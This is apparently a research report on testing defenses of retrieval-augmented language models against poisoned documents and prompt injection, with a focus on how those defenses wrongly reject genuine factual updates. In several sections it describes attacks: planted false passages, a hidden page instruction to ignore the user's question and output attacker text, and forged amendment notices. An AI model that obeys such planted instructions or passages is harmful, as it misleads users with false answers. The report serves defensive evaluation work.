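A defense that fails only on facts that have changed will show a clear drop in accuracy on a test made up mostly of questions about such facts. A few existing question sets come close to this. Their designers had other purposes, but we can already learn something about the defenses from their results, and their methods are worth reusing.

### Five hundred questions asked at several dates

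*RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a new defense and a set of 500 questions such as "Who is the President of the United States?". Each question has correct answers for several years. For each year, the team used a Google search service to collect 50 relevant web pages to represent the web at that time. The answer changes at least once for 77.8% of the questions and twice for 51.6%.

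The snapshots are reconstructions. One page in the 2015 snapshot comes from an archive of the Obama White House website that opened only in 2017, so the team evidently collected it that year or later. Pages edited since a snapshot's date could contain newer facts.

For the attacks, a DeepSeek model wrote a false answer for each year and a passage supporting it. In one passage, George W. Bush is still in office in 2015. In a second kind of attack, prompt injection, a page contains a hidden instruction for the model to ignore the user's question and output the attacker's text. The planted text ranks 1st, 25th or 50th among the retrieved pages.

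Each system works through the years in order. The older defenses cannot handle history, so the team adapted them in two ways. One version keeps all pages from earlier years, and the other adds only the system's previous answer to the prompt. These are the results with DeepSeek, in percent. The attack columns give accuracy and then attack success rate, with earlier pages kept and the planted text ranked first.

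| Method | Clean, earlier pages kept | Clean, previous answer kept | False passage | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended RAG | 70.8 | 70.7 | 25.7 / 53.2 | 12.4 / 87.0 |
| Astute RAG | 73.5 | 64.2 | 47.9 / 16.6 | 54.3 / 13.0 |
| InstructRAG | 73.4 | 83.1 | 53.5 / 24.5 | 61.4 / 34.5 |
| Voting (Xiang and colleagues) | 67.5 | 59.9 | 45.0 / 34.3 | 61.3 / 18.6 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70.6 | 72.6 | 53.9 / 27.5 | 53.6 / 42.7 |
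| RADAR | 74.0 | 74.0 | 63.6 / 17.5 | 63.6 / 17.9 |

(InstructRAG has the model explain how the documents lead to an answer. RADAR keeps its own record of the previous answer, so its clean score is the same in both columns.)

RADAR is the most accurate under both attacks, but InstructRAG is nine points more accurate on clean pages when the systems keep only their previous answer. In that setup, Astute RAG is 6.5 points below undefended RAG, so it lost at least 9% of the answers that undefended RAG got right. With another model, Grok-4-fast, Astute RAG cut clean accuracy from 44.2% to 25.3%, losing at least 43% of the correct answers. With GPT-4o, it raised accuracy slightly, from 56.1% to 58.9%.

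The Grok result is weak evidence of a failure to accept updates, because in most cases the documents are older than what the model learned in training. The questions don't mention a year. When the pages are from 2015, the answer key for the presidency is Barack Obama, but a model trained in 2024 would recall someone who took office later, so an answer from memory is marked wrong. This is the reverse of the Tarnholt case, where the documents are newer than the model's memory. All the years in the published examples, from 2015 to 2021, fall before the three models' training ended.

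The set could still become a good update test if a tester kept only the snapshots dated after a model's training ended, added new ones, and measured the No RAG baseline, which Chen and colleagues do not report.

### How RADAR weighs its previous answer

RADAR also uses the term "memory", but for the system's own previous answer, not for what the model learned in training.

The model first answers the question separately from each retrieved page. A second, smaller model then scores every pair of answers for agreement (M) and contradiction (C), each from 0 to 1. From these scores, each answer i gets a value Sᵢ for keeping it, which is high if it ranks well and agrees with the majority, and a value Fᵢ for dropping it, which is high if it contradicts the majority. RADAR then labels each answer as kept (y = 1) or dropped (y = 0) so as to minimize

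E(y) = Σ [yᵢFᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)Sᵢ] + Σ Mᵢⱼ|yᵢ − yⱼ|.

The first sum penalizes keeping contradicted answers and dropping supported ones, and the second penalizes splitting up answers that agree. A standard min-cut algorithm finds the exact minimum.

From the second snapshot on, the previous answer joins the others as an extra item, the memory node. Its value for keeping comes from Bayes' rule:

S = πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L)),

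where π is the average support that the previous answer had from the previous pages, and L is its average support from the new ones. The value for dropping it, F, uses the same formula with contradiction in place of support.

Suppose that when the system last answered "Amsel", eight of ten pages supported that answer and one contradicted it. In the new snapshot, two pages support it and six name Lanner. Then S = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.5, and F = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36) = 0.14. The weight for keeping the old answer is still greater than the weight for dropping it, although the new pages oppose it three to one. The six pages naming Lanner would probably decide the final answer anyway. If the system did answer "Amsel" again and the next snapshot looked the same, S would fall to 0.06 and F would rise to 0.69, so the weight for dropping the old answer would be greater.

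The risk is greatest when few pages report the change. In a failure that Chen and colleagues describe, the correct answer changed from Barcelona in 2015 to Real Madrid in 2016, and only one useful page had the new answer. A planted passage ranked above it. RADAR filtered out the true page, and the memory node preserved the old answer. (The question in this example is who won the FIFA Men's World Cup, which national teams contest. The answers are winners of the Club World Cup, so the item itself needs correcting.)

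Without the memory node, RADAR scored only 54.1% on clean pages, about 17 points below undefended RAG. The full version scored 74.0%, but the node may not account for all of the improvement. The full version's prompt for writing the final answer forbids the model to correct anything in the selected answers, even if it seems outdated. That instruction alone could raise the score by many points on a test where the documents are often older than the model's own knowledge.

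### News questions that memory does not cover

Xiang and colleagues tested their voting defense on RealTimeQA, which releases questions about current events in dated batches. If a batch is newer than the model, the answers have to come from the retrieved pages. But many of these are the easier kind of passages-only question, because a question about last week's news often has no earlier answer that the model could have learned in training.

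Chen and colleagues ran all six methods on this set. With DeepSeek and ten clean pages per question, undefended RAG, ReliabilityRAG and RADAR each answered 75% correctly. InstructRAG scored 73% and voting 69%. Astute RAG scored 35%, missing more than half of the questions that undefended RAG got right.

Astute RAG may have relied too much on DeepSeek's memory, which didn't cover the news in question, but something else must have gone wrong. With the same model, its accuracy also fell from 70% to 27% on Natural Questions and from 76% to 45% on TriviaQA, where memory should help. Wang and colleagues had found gains on both datasets. Perhaps DeepSeek handles the method's multi-step prompt poorly.

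The results with two other models are more informative. They come from an attack that puts an injected instruction in the last of 50 pages, which is close to a test on clean documents for both defenses in the table. Each figure is accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Astute RAG, Grok-4-fast | Voting, Grok-4-fast | Astute RAG, GPT-4o | Voting, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 67 | 70 | 69 | 71 |
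| Natural Questions | 50 | 62 | 51 | 65 |
| RealTimeQA | 20 | 69 | 43 | 72 |

On TriviaQA, where models can answer many questions from memory, Astute RAG is nearly as accurate as a defense that doesn't use memory. It trails that defense by 12 to 14 points on Natural Questions and by 29 to 49 points on RealTimeQA. Only 4 to 5% of its RealTimeQA answers were the attacker's, so the attack explains little of the gap. Astute RAG could be relying mostly on memory, or it could be declining to answer whenever its memory doesn't contain an answer. Either would produce this pattern, and accuracy figures can't distinguish between them.

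This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, in which Astute RAG with GPT-4o mini accepted most answers that were missing from the model's memory. The benchmark's questions were old, each had only five passages, and the team had dropped questions that undefended RAG declined to answer. The prompts may also have behaved differently in the two reruns. At a minimum, how often Astute RAG accepts new information from documents seems to vary a great deal with the model and the test.

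Defense papers that use RealTimeQA should report the batch's date as well as the No RAG baseline, because newer models' training data already covers the events in older batches.

### A genuine amendment to the building rules

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a master's thesis from November 2026, is unusual in testing a defense on a real official change. It uses LightRAG and 150 questions about UK building guidance. LightRAG retrieves text passages and also consults a graph of entities and their relations. A language model builds the graph during indexing and writes a short description of each entity and relation.

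The thesis tests three defenses, alone and combined, none of which uses the model's memory. A source filter ranks passages lower if their file is not on an approved list. A graph check removes relations that contradict a table of official values. A generation-stage check withholds any answer containing a sentence that the cited text does not support.

The loss of accuracy on clean documents depended heavily on the setup. The source filter also penalizes passages that rank high on one retrieval path and are missing from the others. When one of those paths was LightRAG's local search, which starts from entities, accuracy did not change, but it fell by 32 points with the global search, which starts from relations and themes.

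The generation-stage check was worse: on questions the attack did not target, accuracy was 90% with no defense and 15% with this check. Every configuration with the check lost 58 to 74 points. It withheld answers because it could not confirm them, and in the main experiment it never found a contradiction. LightRAG cites whole files, so the check compared each sentence with many unrelated passages.

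The source filter's good result on the local path doesn't show how it handles updates, because every clean passage came from an approved file and got the same trust score. A further experiment therefore added a genuine 2026 amendment to the fire-safety guidance and asked 20 questions that depend on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, and 16 with the amendment in the collection and on the approved list. When the amendment was in the collection but not on the list, the system answered 17 correctly, even though the filter should have kept the amendment out.

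The filter did not appear to reduce accuracy, but it had blocked the amendment's text. In 48 captured prompts, none of the retrieved passages contained the amendment's distinctive wording. For 14 of the 16 questions where the researcher could check, that wording reached the model through the graph descriptions instead. The passage false-rejection rate for the amendment was therefore close to 100%, while the answer false-rejection rate was zero. Planted text can also reach the model through the graph descriptions. In a RAG system without a graph, the same filter would probably leave the user with about 3 right answers out of 20.

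Even for this system, 20 questions are too few to establish much. The filtered system kept all 16 answers that it gave correctly when the amendment was on the list. With no losses in 16 trials, the upper 95% limit on the true loss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 17%. A filter that lost one amended answer in ten would still show no loss in nearly one such test out of five. The calculation also treats the questions as independent, although they all come from one amendment. If the filter had blocked that document completely, most of the questions would have failed together. Twenty questions about 20 different amendments would be more informative.

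### When the documents are the ones out of date

So far, this report has treated rejecting a document in favor of the model's memory as a problem. It can also be the correct choice, because collections contain old pages and a newly trained model may have more recent information.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals, which are once-correct answers that a later official source replaced. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For each reversal, they wrote two short documents in the same format, one supporting the old answer and one supporting the new. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without documents but wrongly after reading the outdated document.

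One outdated document, with a plain header and no instruction to trust it, flipped 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. These rates come from 53 and 51 questions, apparently all medical. With an instruction to follow the document over prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test of a stronger model, GPT-5.5, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

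The best argument for letting the model's memory influence its answers is that a system that relies entirely on what it retrieves will lose many correct answers when the collection is poorly maintained, even without an attacker. A knowledge-consistency defense might preserve some of them, although Ahmed and colleagues did not test one.

Such a defense also puts useful corrections at risk: in the same benchmark, six models that were given up-to-date medical documents and told to follow them corrected 97 to 100% of their wrong answers. Whether it is better to favor documents or memory depends on which is more often out of date, and that differs between a newsroom with daily feeds and a company that hasn't cleaned its shared drive in years. An update test should therefore include some questions where the model has the new answer in memory and the documents are old, because otherwise a system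 that always followed the documents would get a perfect score.

Dates in the passages helped only a little. For 50 reversals, the team kept the outdated document the same and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. Moving that date past the point where the document stopped applying reduced the share of old answers by only 4 to 14 percentage points. When the prompt also included the date the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47. A test in which every new passage includes a notice that it replaces the old rule could be much easier than real use, so the passages should contain only the dates and notices that the live collection has.

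### From an official change to a test question

Official records that date their changes, such as court opinions, regulators' notices, software release notes or company registers, are a good source of update questions. For each change, the tester writes down the question, the old answer, the new answer and the day the new one took effect, which may be well after the announcement. When the construction thesis tried LightRAG on larger collections containing amendments due to start 18 days later, the system presented a future rule as current in one of five such questions.

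The tester should also save both versions of the source page, because official sites delete and move pages. Automatic capture worked for only 39 of the 87 medical sources in the stale-document benchmark, so the tester will have to save some pages by hand.

Next, the tester checks whether the model gives the old answer by asking the question without documents, several times and in more than one wording. If the defense has its own prompt for writing a memory passage, the tester runs that too, since it can bring out facts that a direct question misses. A question belongs in the update group only if the model keeps giving the old answer. If the model gives the new answer, the question is static for that model. If it gives no answer or an unrelated one, the question goes into a separate group.

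This step can eliminate most of the candidates. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 61% of the recent medical reversals in the stale-document benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.5 87%. At most 13% of such candidates would therefore qualify for Claude, so a set of 100 update questions would need about 770 candidates. Collecting changes that took effect after the model's training ended is more efficient.

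Each update question needs a control, a similar question whose answer stayed the same. The two should match in subject, difficulty and kind of source, and have the same number of passages, with equally recent dates. The control measures how many correct answers the defense loses just by removing text. If a defense loses 30% of correct answers on update questions and 8% on their controls, about 22 points of the loss are due to the change in the answer. Ahmed and colleagues compared recent reversals with long-settled ones, but they did not match the questions individually, and they acknowledge that the recent ones may have been harder.

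The mix of passages matters as much as the questions. With five passages per question, the tester could run every question with five new passages, then with three new and two old, then with one new and four old. The order of the passages should vary, since models may favor whichever comes first. The tester could also run one version with independently written reports and another with near-copies of a single press release, because a filter like TrustRAG's first stage may keep the independent reports and delete the near-copies.

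The tester runs every combination several times with the defense on and several times with it off, and logs which passages the defense removed. The log distinguishes a report that never reached the model from one that the model received but rejected. The tester should then rerun the same questions with planted passages added, to check whether a defense that accepts real updates also blocks forged ones.

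Searching an answer for the new value is not enough to score it, because the answer may name both the old and new values and recommend the wrong one. In one experiment in the construction thesis, forged amendment notices got into all 18 answers, but the scoring still marked many of those answers correct because they also mentioned the true value. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model label each answer as current, superseded or unclear. Its labels matched the final human labels for 92.5% of 200 answers. The two human annotators had at first agreed on only 76%, so the tester should have people check a sample and settle the difficult cases.

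For each new model, the tester asks the questions again without documents and replaces those the model now answers correctly. Older versions of the question set should stay unchanged so that earlier results remain comparable.

### One question, start to finish

In June 2024 the US Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which ended the 40-year-old doctrine of Chevron deference. Under that doctrine, a court had to accept any reasonable reading of an ambiguous law by the agency in charge of it. Now the court decides for itself what the law means. Llama 3.1's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, so a question about the change could be an update question for that model.

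The question might be "When a law that a federal agency administers is ambiguous, whose reading does a court follow?" The old answer is the agency's, if reasonable, and the new answer is the court's own. The official sources for these answers are the Supreme Court's 1984 and 2024 opinions. The question stays in the update group only if Llama gives the old answer every time it is asked without documents.

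A suitable control question is "What test does a federal court apply to an agency's factual findings after a formal hearing?" The answer, "substantial evidence", was the same before and after the decision.

For the main question, the new passages might be extracts from the 2024 opinion, law-firm notes and news reports. The old ones might come from agency handbooks and textbooks that describe deference as current law. The control gets passages from the same two periods, but they all give the same answer. These invented results show how to read one run.

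| New and old passages | Main question, undefended | Main question, defended | Control, undefended | Control, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 new, 0 old | Court (right) | Court (right) | Right | Right |
| 3 new, 2 old | Court (right) | Agency (wrong) | Right | Right |
| 1 new, 4 old | Agency (wrong) | Agency (wrong) | Right | Right |

The middle row is a false rejection, because undefended RAG answered with the new rule and the defended system answered with the old one. The control suggests that the defense did not simply damage every answer. The bottom row does not count toward the answer false-rejection rate, because undefended RAG was wrong too, but it shows how much outdated text this system can tolerate. If the log for the middle row shows that all three new passages reached the model, the model must have rejected them when it compared them with its memory.

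The tester would then add a planted passage claiming, for example, that courts must now refer ambiguous laws back to Congress. A useful defense would reject this claim and still accept the real decision, even though both contradict what Llama learned in training.

A model trained in 2025 or later will probably have *Loper Bright* in its training data, so the question will no longer test whether a defense accepts updates. It can move to the stale-document part of the set, where the system gets only the old handbooks and textbooks. There, a defense that checks documents against what the model learned in training may improve the answer.

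## Building tests from counterfactual and invented facts

Collecting changes like *Loper Bright* is slow, and each new model learns some of them in training. A tester can instead edit a passage to contradict a fact the model remembers. Software can produce thousands of these counterfactual passages and control how strongly each one contradicts the model's memory. But the passages are false, so a poisoning defense may be right to reject them.

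### Swapping the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated the editing in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their software finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or place, picks a substitute answer, and replaces every mention of the original answer in the supporting passage. The substitute then counts as the correct answer. In one edited passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still outputs "Germany".

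The choice of substitute controls how far the passage departs from memory.

| Substitution | What replaces the answer | What "Ruth Amsel" might become |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | Another name for the same thing | R. J. Amsel |
| Corpus | A random answer of the same type from the dataset | Some other person |
| Popularity | Something of the same type, within a chosen range of fame | An obscure or a famous person |
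| Type swap | An answer of a different type | 42 |

Alias substitution is a useful control because the alias doesn't contradict the original answer. Even so, the model gave neither the original answer nor the alias at least 15% of the time. Some of those answers were correct but worded differently, and the strict scoring didn't recognize them. Testers should subtract this kind of loss before attributing the rest to a defense.

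Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unedited passage. Their main measure is the memorization ratio,

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is the share of edited passages after which the model gives the original answer, and p_s the share after which it gives the substitute. On questions resembling the training data, M rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Adding edited passages to the training data cut it from 27.1% to 1.9% on one such set. (A model trained that way would presumably believe planted passages more readily too.)

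The ratio can mislead when used to evaluate defenses, because it ignores refusals. If a system gives the original answer to 10 of 100 questions, gives the substitute to 10 and declines to answer the other 80, M is 50%, even though the system gave the passage's answer only 10% of the time.

### Writing the passage from scratch

Swapping a name in a passage often leaves clues to the original. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of a passage that names London as the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument. They instead had a language model write whole new passages in four steps.

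1. The model under test answers a question without documents and writes a passage supporting its answer.
2. Software picks a different answer of the same type, and ChatGPT writes a passage supporting that one.
3. A separate model checks that each passage supports its answer.
4. The model under test answers again with its own passage as the only evidence. If its answer changes, the question is dropped, because the memory was not firm.

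When given two of these generated passages and nothing else, GPT-4 kept its remembered answer on 8.9% of PopQA questions, a measure called the memorization ratio. With one generated passage and one passage from its own memory, the ratio was 65.4%. This mix resembles Astute RAG, which adds a memory passage to the retrieved ones. Even when generated passages outnumbered the memory passage two to one, the ratio was 50.3%. Passage order also affected the ratio, moving it from 33% to 83% for Llama 2 7B.

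Newer models behave similarly, though the effect seems smaller. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, each with a single sentence asserting a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first answered from memory and then received the sentence as a new source contradicting their answer, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In this second setup, well-known facts were harder to override. Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects but only 53.8% of the most popular.

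The instructions had an even larger effect. All five models nearly always followed the sentence when told to use only the document, but only 6 to 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. A test therefore has to use the defense's actual prompts, including any warning that documents may be unreliable.

Two recent projects improve the controls. *MemoReason* (2026) generates factual and fictitious versions of each document from the same template, giving them the same structure and questions that follow the same logic. Otherwise, a lower score on fictitious documents might only mean that they were harder to read. *ReCon* (2026) checks how each model answers without documents, since a passage that contradicts one model's memory may agree with another's.

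### When rejecting the passage is correct

Every sentence in that experiment was meant to be wrong, so a follow rate of 99.1% is nearly the worst possible result for a system under attack, although it seems excellent for one that needs to accept updates. Longpre and colleagues noticed the same ambiguity. They mostly treat ignoring the passage as a fault, but they suggest that ignoring an absurd substitute might give some protection against poisoning.

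Benchmark designers differ on which answer to count as correct when a passage contains a false claim. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) includes about 1,000 science questions with passages claiming, for example, that wood is magnetic. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage, and the false answer counts as correct. According to *HalluLens* (2025), models often answered from common knowledge instead, which lowered their scores. In another part of *FaithEval*, an original passage appears beside an edited one, and the correct response is "conflict".

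*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* reuses the paired passages but counts only the original answer as correct. Under this scoring, Astute RAG raised accuracy from 27.3% to 37.1% with Llama 3.3 70B and from 21.0% to 34.0% with GPT-4o mini. If the edited passages had been genuine corrections, the answers that produced those gains would have been wrong.

There are good reasons for a model to sometimes reject what its documents say. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in clinical trial reports with substitutes ranging from made-up words to toxic substances. Leading models overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence and answered confidently, without caveats. A defense that rejected those passages would be working correctly, but a test that scored every rejection as a loss would penalize it.

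### A limit on any defense that sees only text and memory

The difficulty has an exact form. Let x be everything a defense can see, namely the question, the model's memory and the text of the retrieved passages. Let a(x) be the probability that the system follows a passage that contradicts its memory. Write U for the distribution of x when that passage is a true update, and P for the distribution when an attacker planted it. The two error rates are

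R = 1 − E_U[a(x)], the share of true updates rejected, and

A = E_P[a(x)], the share of planted passages accepted.

Adding them gives

R + A = 1 − (E_U[a(x)] − E_P[a(x)]).

If updates and planted passages look alike, U and P are the same distribution, the bracket is zero, and R + A = 1. A defense that rejects 95% of planted passages then also rejects 95% of updates. Better prompts or a larger model can shift errors between R and A but can't change their sum.

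Usually the two kinds of passage differ somewhat. The total variation distance measures by how much:

TV(U, P) = ½ Σ |U(x) − P(x)|.

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The average of a(x) cannot differ between U and P by more than this distance, so

R + A ≥ 1 − TV(U, P).

This is a standard result in statistics. *Lecture 9* (Mazumdar, 2016) gives it as Le Cam's identity, in which the lowest possible average error is ½ − ½TV when both kinds are equally common, where TV is the total variation distance between their distributions. *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ruf and Ramdas, 2026) describes Le Cam's version for sets of distributions, which suits an attacker who can write in several styles. The lowest possible error then depends on the distance from the updates to the nearest mixture of those styles.

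For a small invented case, suppose that passages about a new chief executive come in three forms.

| Form of the passage | Share of true updates | Share of planted passages | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the handover in detail | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Announces the change briefly | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Gives only the new name | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, so R + A is at least 0.7, or 70%. A defense that accepts only detailed passages reaches this minimum, rejecting 50% of updates and accepting 20% of planted passages. A defense that also accepts brief announcements reaches it too, rejecting 20% of updates and accepting 50% of planted passages.

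If an operator insists on accepting no more than 5% of planted passages, the best available rule is to accept one in four detailed passages, chosen at random, and reject everything else. This rule accepts only 12.5% of the updates. If the attacker starts writing in the same proportions as honest reporters, the distance falls to zero and the trade-off gets worse.

Wording that announces an update cannot settle the matter, because some attacks present the false passage as a correction, as Kumar and Sahaym note.

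Memory can still help despite the limit, because the question is part of x and a planted passage about a stable fact, such as the capital of France, is unlike most real updates. Memory helps much less when the attacker picks a fact that could easily have changed. Several independent reports can also increase the distance if the attacker cannot imitate them.

### The same text from two sources

To get past the limit, a defense needs information the attacker cannot easily copy, such as a passage's origin. Suppose 90% of true updates come from authorized sources, compared with 5% of planted passages. The distance is now 0.85, even if the wording is identical. Accepting only authorized sources rejects 10% of true updates and accepts 5% of planted passages, so the two error rates sum to 15%.

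This also answers the objection to counterfactual tests. Before the test, the tester writes down a source policy, which states which sources can change which facts, and uses it to define the correct answer. For Tarnholt Ferries, the policy might be that the company register and the company's own announcements can change who counts as chief executive, but a public forum cannot. The passage is false in the real world, but that no longer matters because an authorized source has reported the change within the test.

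Each counterfactual passage then appears twice in the same words. One copy comes from the register, and the system should answer "Lanner". The other comes from the forum, and the system should keep "Amsel" or report that the change is unconfirmed. The tester runs both copies with the defense on and off and scores the answers. These are invented results for three systems.

| System | Follows authorized copy | Follows unauthorized copy | R + A |
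|---|---|---|---|
| Believes every passage | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Relies on memory | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Uses the source | 92% | 6% | 14% |

An ordinary counterfactual test would show only one of the middle columns. The first system would look very good on a test of accepting updates and very bad on a test of resisting attacks, and the reverse would be true of the second.

The collection's own software has to record the source in a field when it takes in a document, since an attacker can type "company register" at the top of a forum post. Kumar and Sahaym make the same distinction in their threat model, where the attacker controls a document's text and anything the document claims about itself, but not the identity attached at intake. The tester should also vary which passages are assigned to which source, so that writing style does not reveal the source.

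Astute RAG's labels show only whether a passage came from the model's memory or from retrieval. As published, it would receive the same input for both copies, so any difference between its two scores would be due to chance. The same is true of TrustRAG if its passages have no source field. A fair comparison would run each defense as published and again with the source added to its prompt.

A true report may appear in an unlisted newspaper days before it reaches the register, and a defense that follows the source policy will reject it until then. An authorized source can also be wrong or hacked. Kumar and Sahaym's threat model excludes fluent falsehoods from legitimate sources, and the paired test doesn't cover them either.

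### Company facts that no model has seen

Another approach is to invent facts that no model could have learned. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces DRQA, a test built from 568 made-up facts about fictional companies. One of them is that Lee's Market cut its food waste by 8% in the second quarter of 2024. Every model tested scored 0% without documents, so any correct answer has to come from the documents.

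Each question comes with four kinds of document.

| Kind | What it contains | Number in a set of 5 | Number in a set of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The current value | 1 | 1 |
| Misinforming | A plausible wrong value, with mild hedging such as "pretty sure" | 1 | 2 |
| Outdated | A value that was right 6 months to 3 years earlier | 1 | 2 |
| Irrelevant | Related material that doesn't answer the question | 2 | 5 |

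With ordinary prompting, Qwen3.5-9B answered 17.8% correctly from five documents and 10.6% from ten. Li and colleagues' method, which favors documents that seem sufficient to answer the question, raised these scores to 21.5% and 13.0%. All these scores are surprisingly low. With five documents, choosing at random among the three that give a value should be right about 33% of the time. Perhaps the model finds the wrong values more easily because the correct documents surround the answer with unrelated text. The scoring may also be too strict. A language model graded the answers, and the team has not checked its grades against human ones.

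Stated dates are also an accidental clue to which documents are wrong. In the sets of ten, at least 786 of the 1,136 outdated documents and 441 of the 1,136 misinforming ones state their own date in the text, but none of the 568 correct ones do. A filter that deleted every document stating its date would remove at least 54% of the wrong documents and none of the correct ones. On a real news feed, the same filter would also delete many correct articles.

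DRQA is a good test of whether a system can use private information and tell current documents from old ones. It doesn't test the difficult case for a knowledge-consistency defense, in which the model's memory is outdated, because the model has no memory of Lee's Market. DRQA also has no conflicts between sources of different authority, such as a draft slide deck and an approved report, although a tester could add these with paired copies.

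A tester with an open model could create the missing memory by training the model on the old invented values and then supplying documents with the new ones. Longpre and colleagues did something similar, because their models had trained on many of the original answers before they received the edited passages.

### From test scores to real updates

Synthetic passages differ from those a retriever finds. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) compares two synthetic sets with DRUID, a set of naturally occurring evidence. Llama 3.1 8B's memory conflicted with 97% of the supporting passages in CounterFact, a synthetic set of simple edited facts, but with only 58% of those in DRUID. DRUID's evidence was also longer, more hedged and less direct. A rejection rate measured on synthetic passages is therefore a poor estimate of the accuracy lost in everyday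 use.

The choice of facts can also affect a test's results. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages persuade models least on facts that change over time or are in dispute. Jeripity Venkata found no link between how often a fact had been edited and how easily passages persuaded models, but almost all of the questions were about stable facts, such as who directed a film. A counterfactual test built from film directors could therefore overstate how readily a defended model accepts updates. Officeholders, prices and regulations would be better choices.

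| Test | What it can show about real updates | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped answers | Whether rejection increases as a passage departs further from memory | How the defense treats a coherent report |
| Generated passages | How much fluent evidence it takes to override memory | Whether accepting the passage was good judgment |
| Paired sources | Whether the defense accepts an authorized change and rejects the same text from elsewhere | How often authorized sources are late or wrong |
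| Invented company facts | Whether the defense accepts information that memory lacks | Whether it gives up an outdated answer |

None of these replaces a test on real changes, but they can reduce the number of defenses that need one. A defense that rejects most counterfactual passages, even when they are well written and come from an authorized source, will probably reject many real updates too. Collecting real changes is slow, so a team could run the paired test first and use real changes only to test the defenses that pass.

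## How to report false rejections

Tests like these produce a log of the passages the defense removed and a list of answers with the defense on and off. The same records can make a defense look harmless or harmful, depending on which numerator and denominator the team chooses.

### Two rates and their denominators

Both rates need a clean collection.

passage false-rejection rate = legitimate passages removed or disregarded / legitimate passages the defense received

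answer false-rejection rate = questions that only undefended RAG got right / all questions that undefended RAG got right

In the passage rate, "received" means different things for different defenses. CleanBase runs before anyone asks a question, so Jin and colleagues divide by every benign document in the collection. TrustRAG filters only what the retriever returns, so a passage counts again each time the retriever returns it. CleanBase's 1.8% on Natural Questions and TrustRAG's 12.2% are therefore not directly comparable. Adding up the passages over all questions is also safer than averaging a rate per question, because a question with no legitimate passages has no rate, and entering it as zero makes the defense look better than it is.

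The negative-flip rate, a measure from work on software updates, is similar to the answer rate but has two definitions. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026), which studies what happens when a search system replaces its retriever, defines it as the share of questions the old retriever served that the new one does not. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the same count by all questions. If undefended RAG gets 60 of 100 questions right and the defense loses 9 of those, the rate is 15% by the first definition and 9% by the second. The second rate shrinks as the undefended system gets worse, so it makes a defense look better when tested on a weak system. Reporting the counts avoids the confusion.

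The scoring rule matters as much as the denominator. Irankhah and Arif measured the share of an old retriever's successes that a new one lost on HotpotQA, where a question can need several passages. The loss was 2.2% when finding any relevant passage counted as a success, and 13.7% when the retriever had to find all of them. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the software that extracts the final answer from a model's output, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

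Jin and colleagues also tested questions that depend on wrongly flagged passages. They sampled 500 benign documents that CleanBase or two other detectors had flagged, and used a model to write a question from each. Without a defense, the retriever found the source document for 93.8% of these questions, averaged over six collections. This fell to 85.0% with CleanBase and 64.1% with TrustRAG. On ordinary questions, CleanBase lowered the equivalent figure only from 53.9% to 53.6%.

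CleanBase's final answers were hardly worse, which supports the argument that other documents often supply the information missing from the rejected ones. But the team scored answers by their similarity in meaning to a reference answer, and "Amsel is the chief executive" and "Lanner is the chief executive" are probably very similar by that measure, even though they name different people.

### Three states of memory and three kinds of lost answer

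A paper should report the answer rate separately for questions on which the model's memory is right, outdated or absent, because the four-group breakdown alone would combine outdated and absent memory. "Absent" can include answers that were never correct.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) splits its questions in a similar way. It measures how often a model that starts with the right answer gives in to a user who objects without evidence, and how often a model that starts with a wrong answer accepts real evidence. A single rate of changed answers would combine unjustified changes with justified ones.

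The passage rate needs the same split. For update questions, it should also have a version that counts only passages supporting the new answer, because removing Amsel's old company profile does not harm someone asking who runs the company today.

When a defense causes a system to lose a correct answer, the system may give the old answer, refuse, or make some other error. A paper should report these outcomes separately because they affect users differently. A user who gets a refusal will look elsewhere, but one who gets an outdated answer such as "Amsel" will believe it and stop looking. Some operators would accept ten refusals to avoid one outdated answer and others would not, and separate counts let them decide for themselves.

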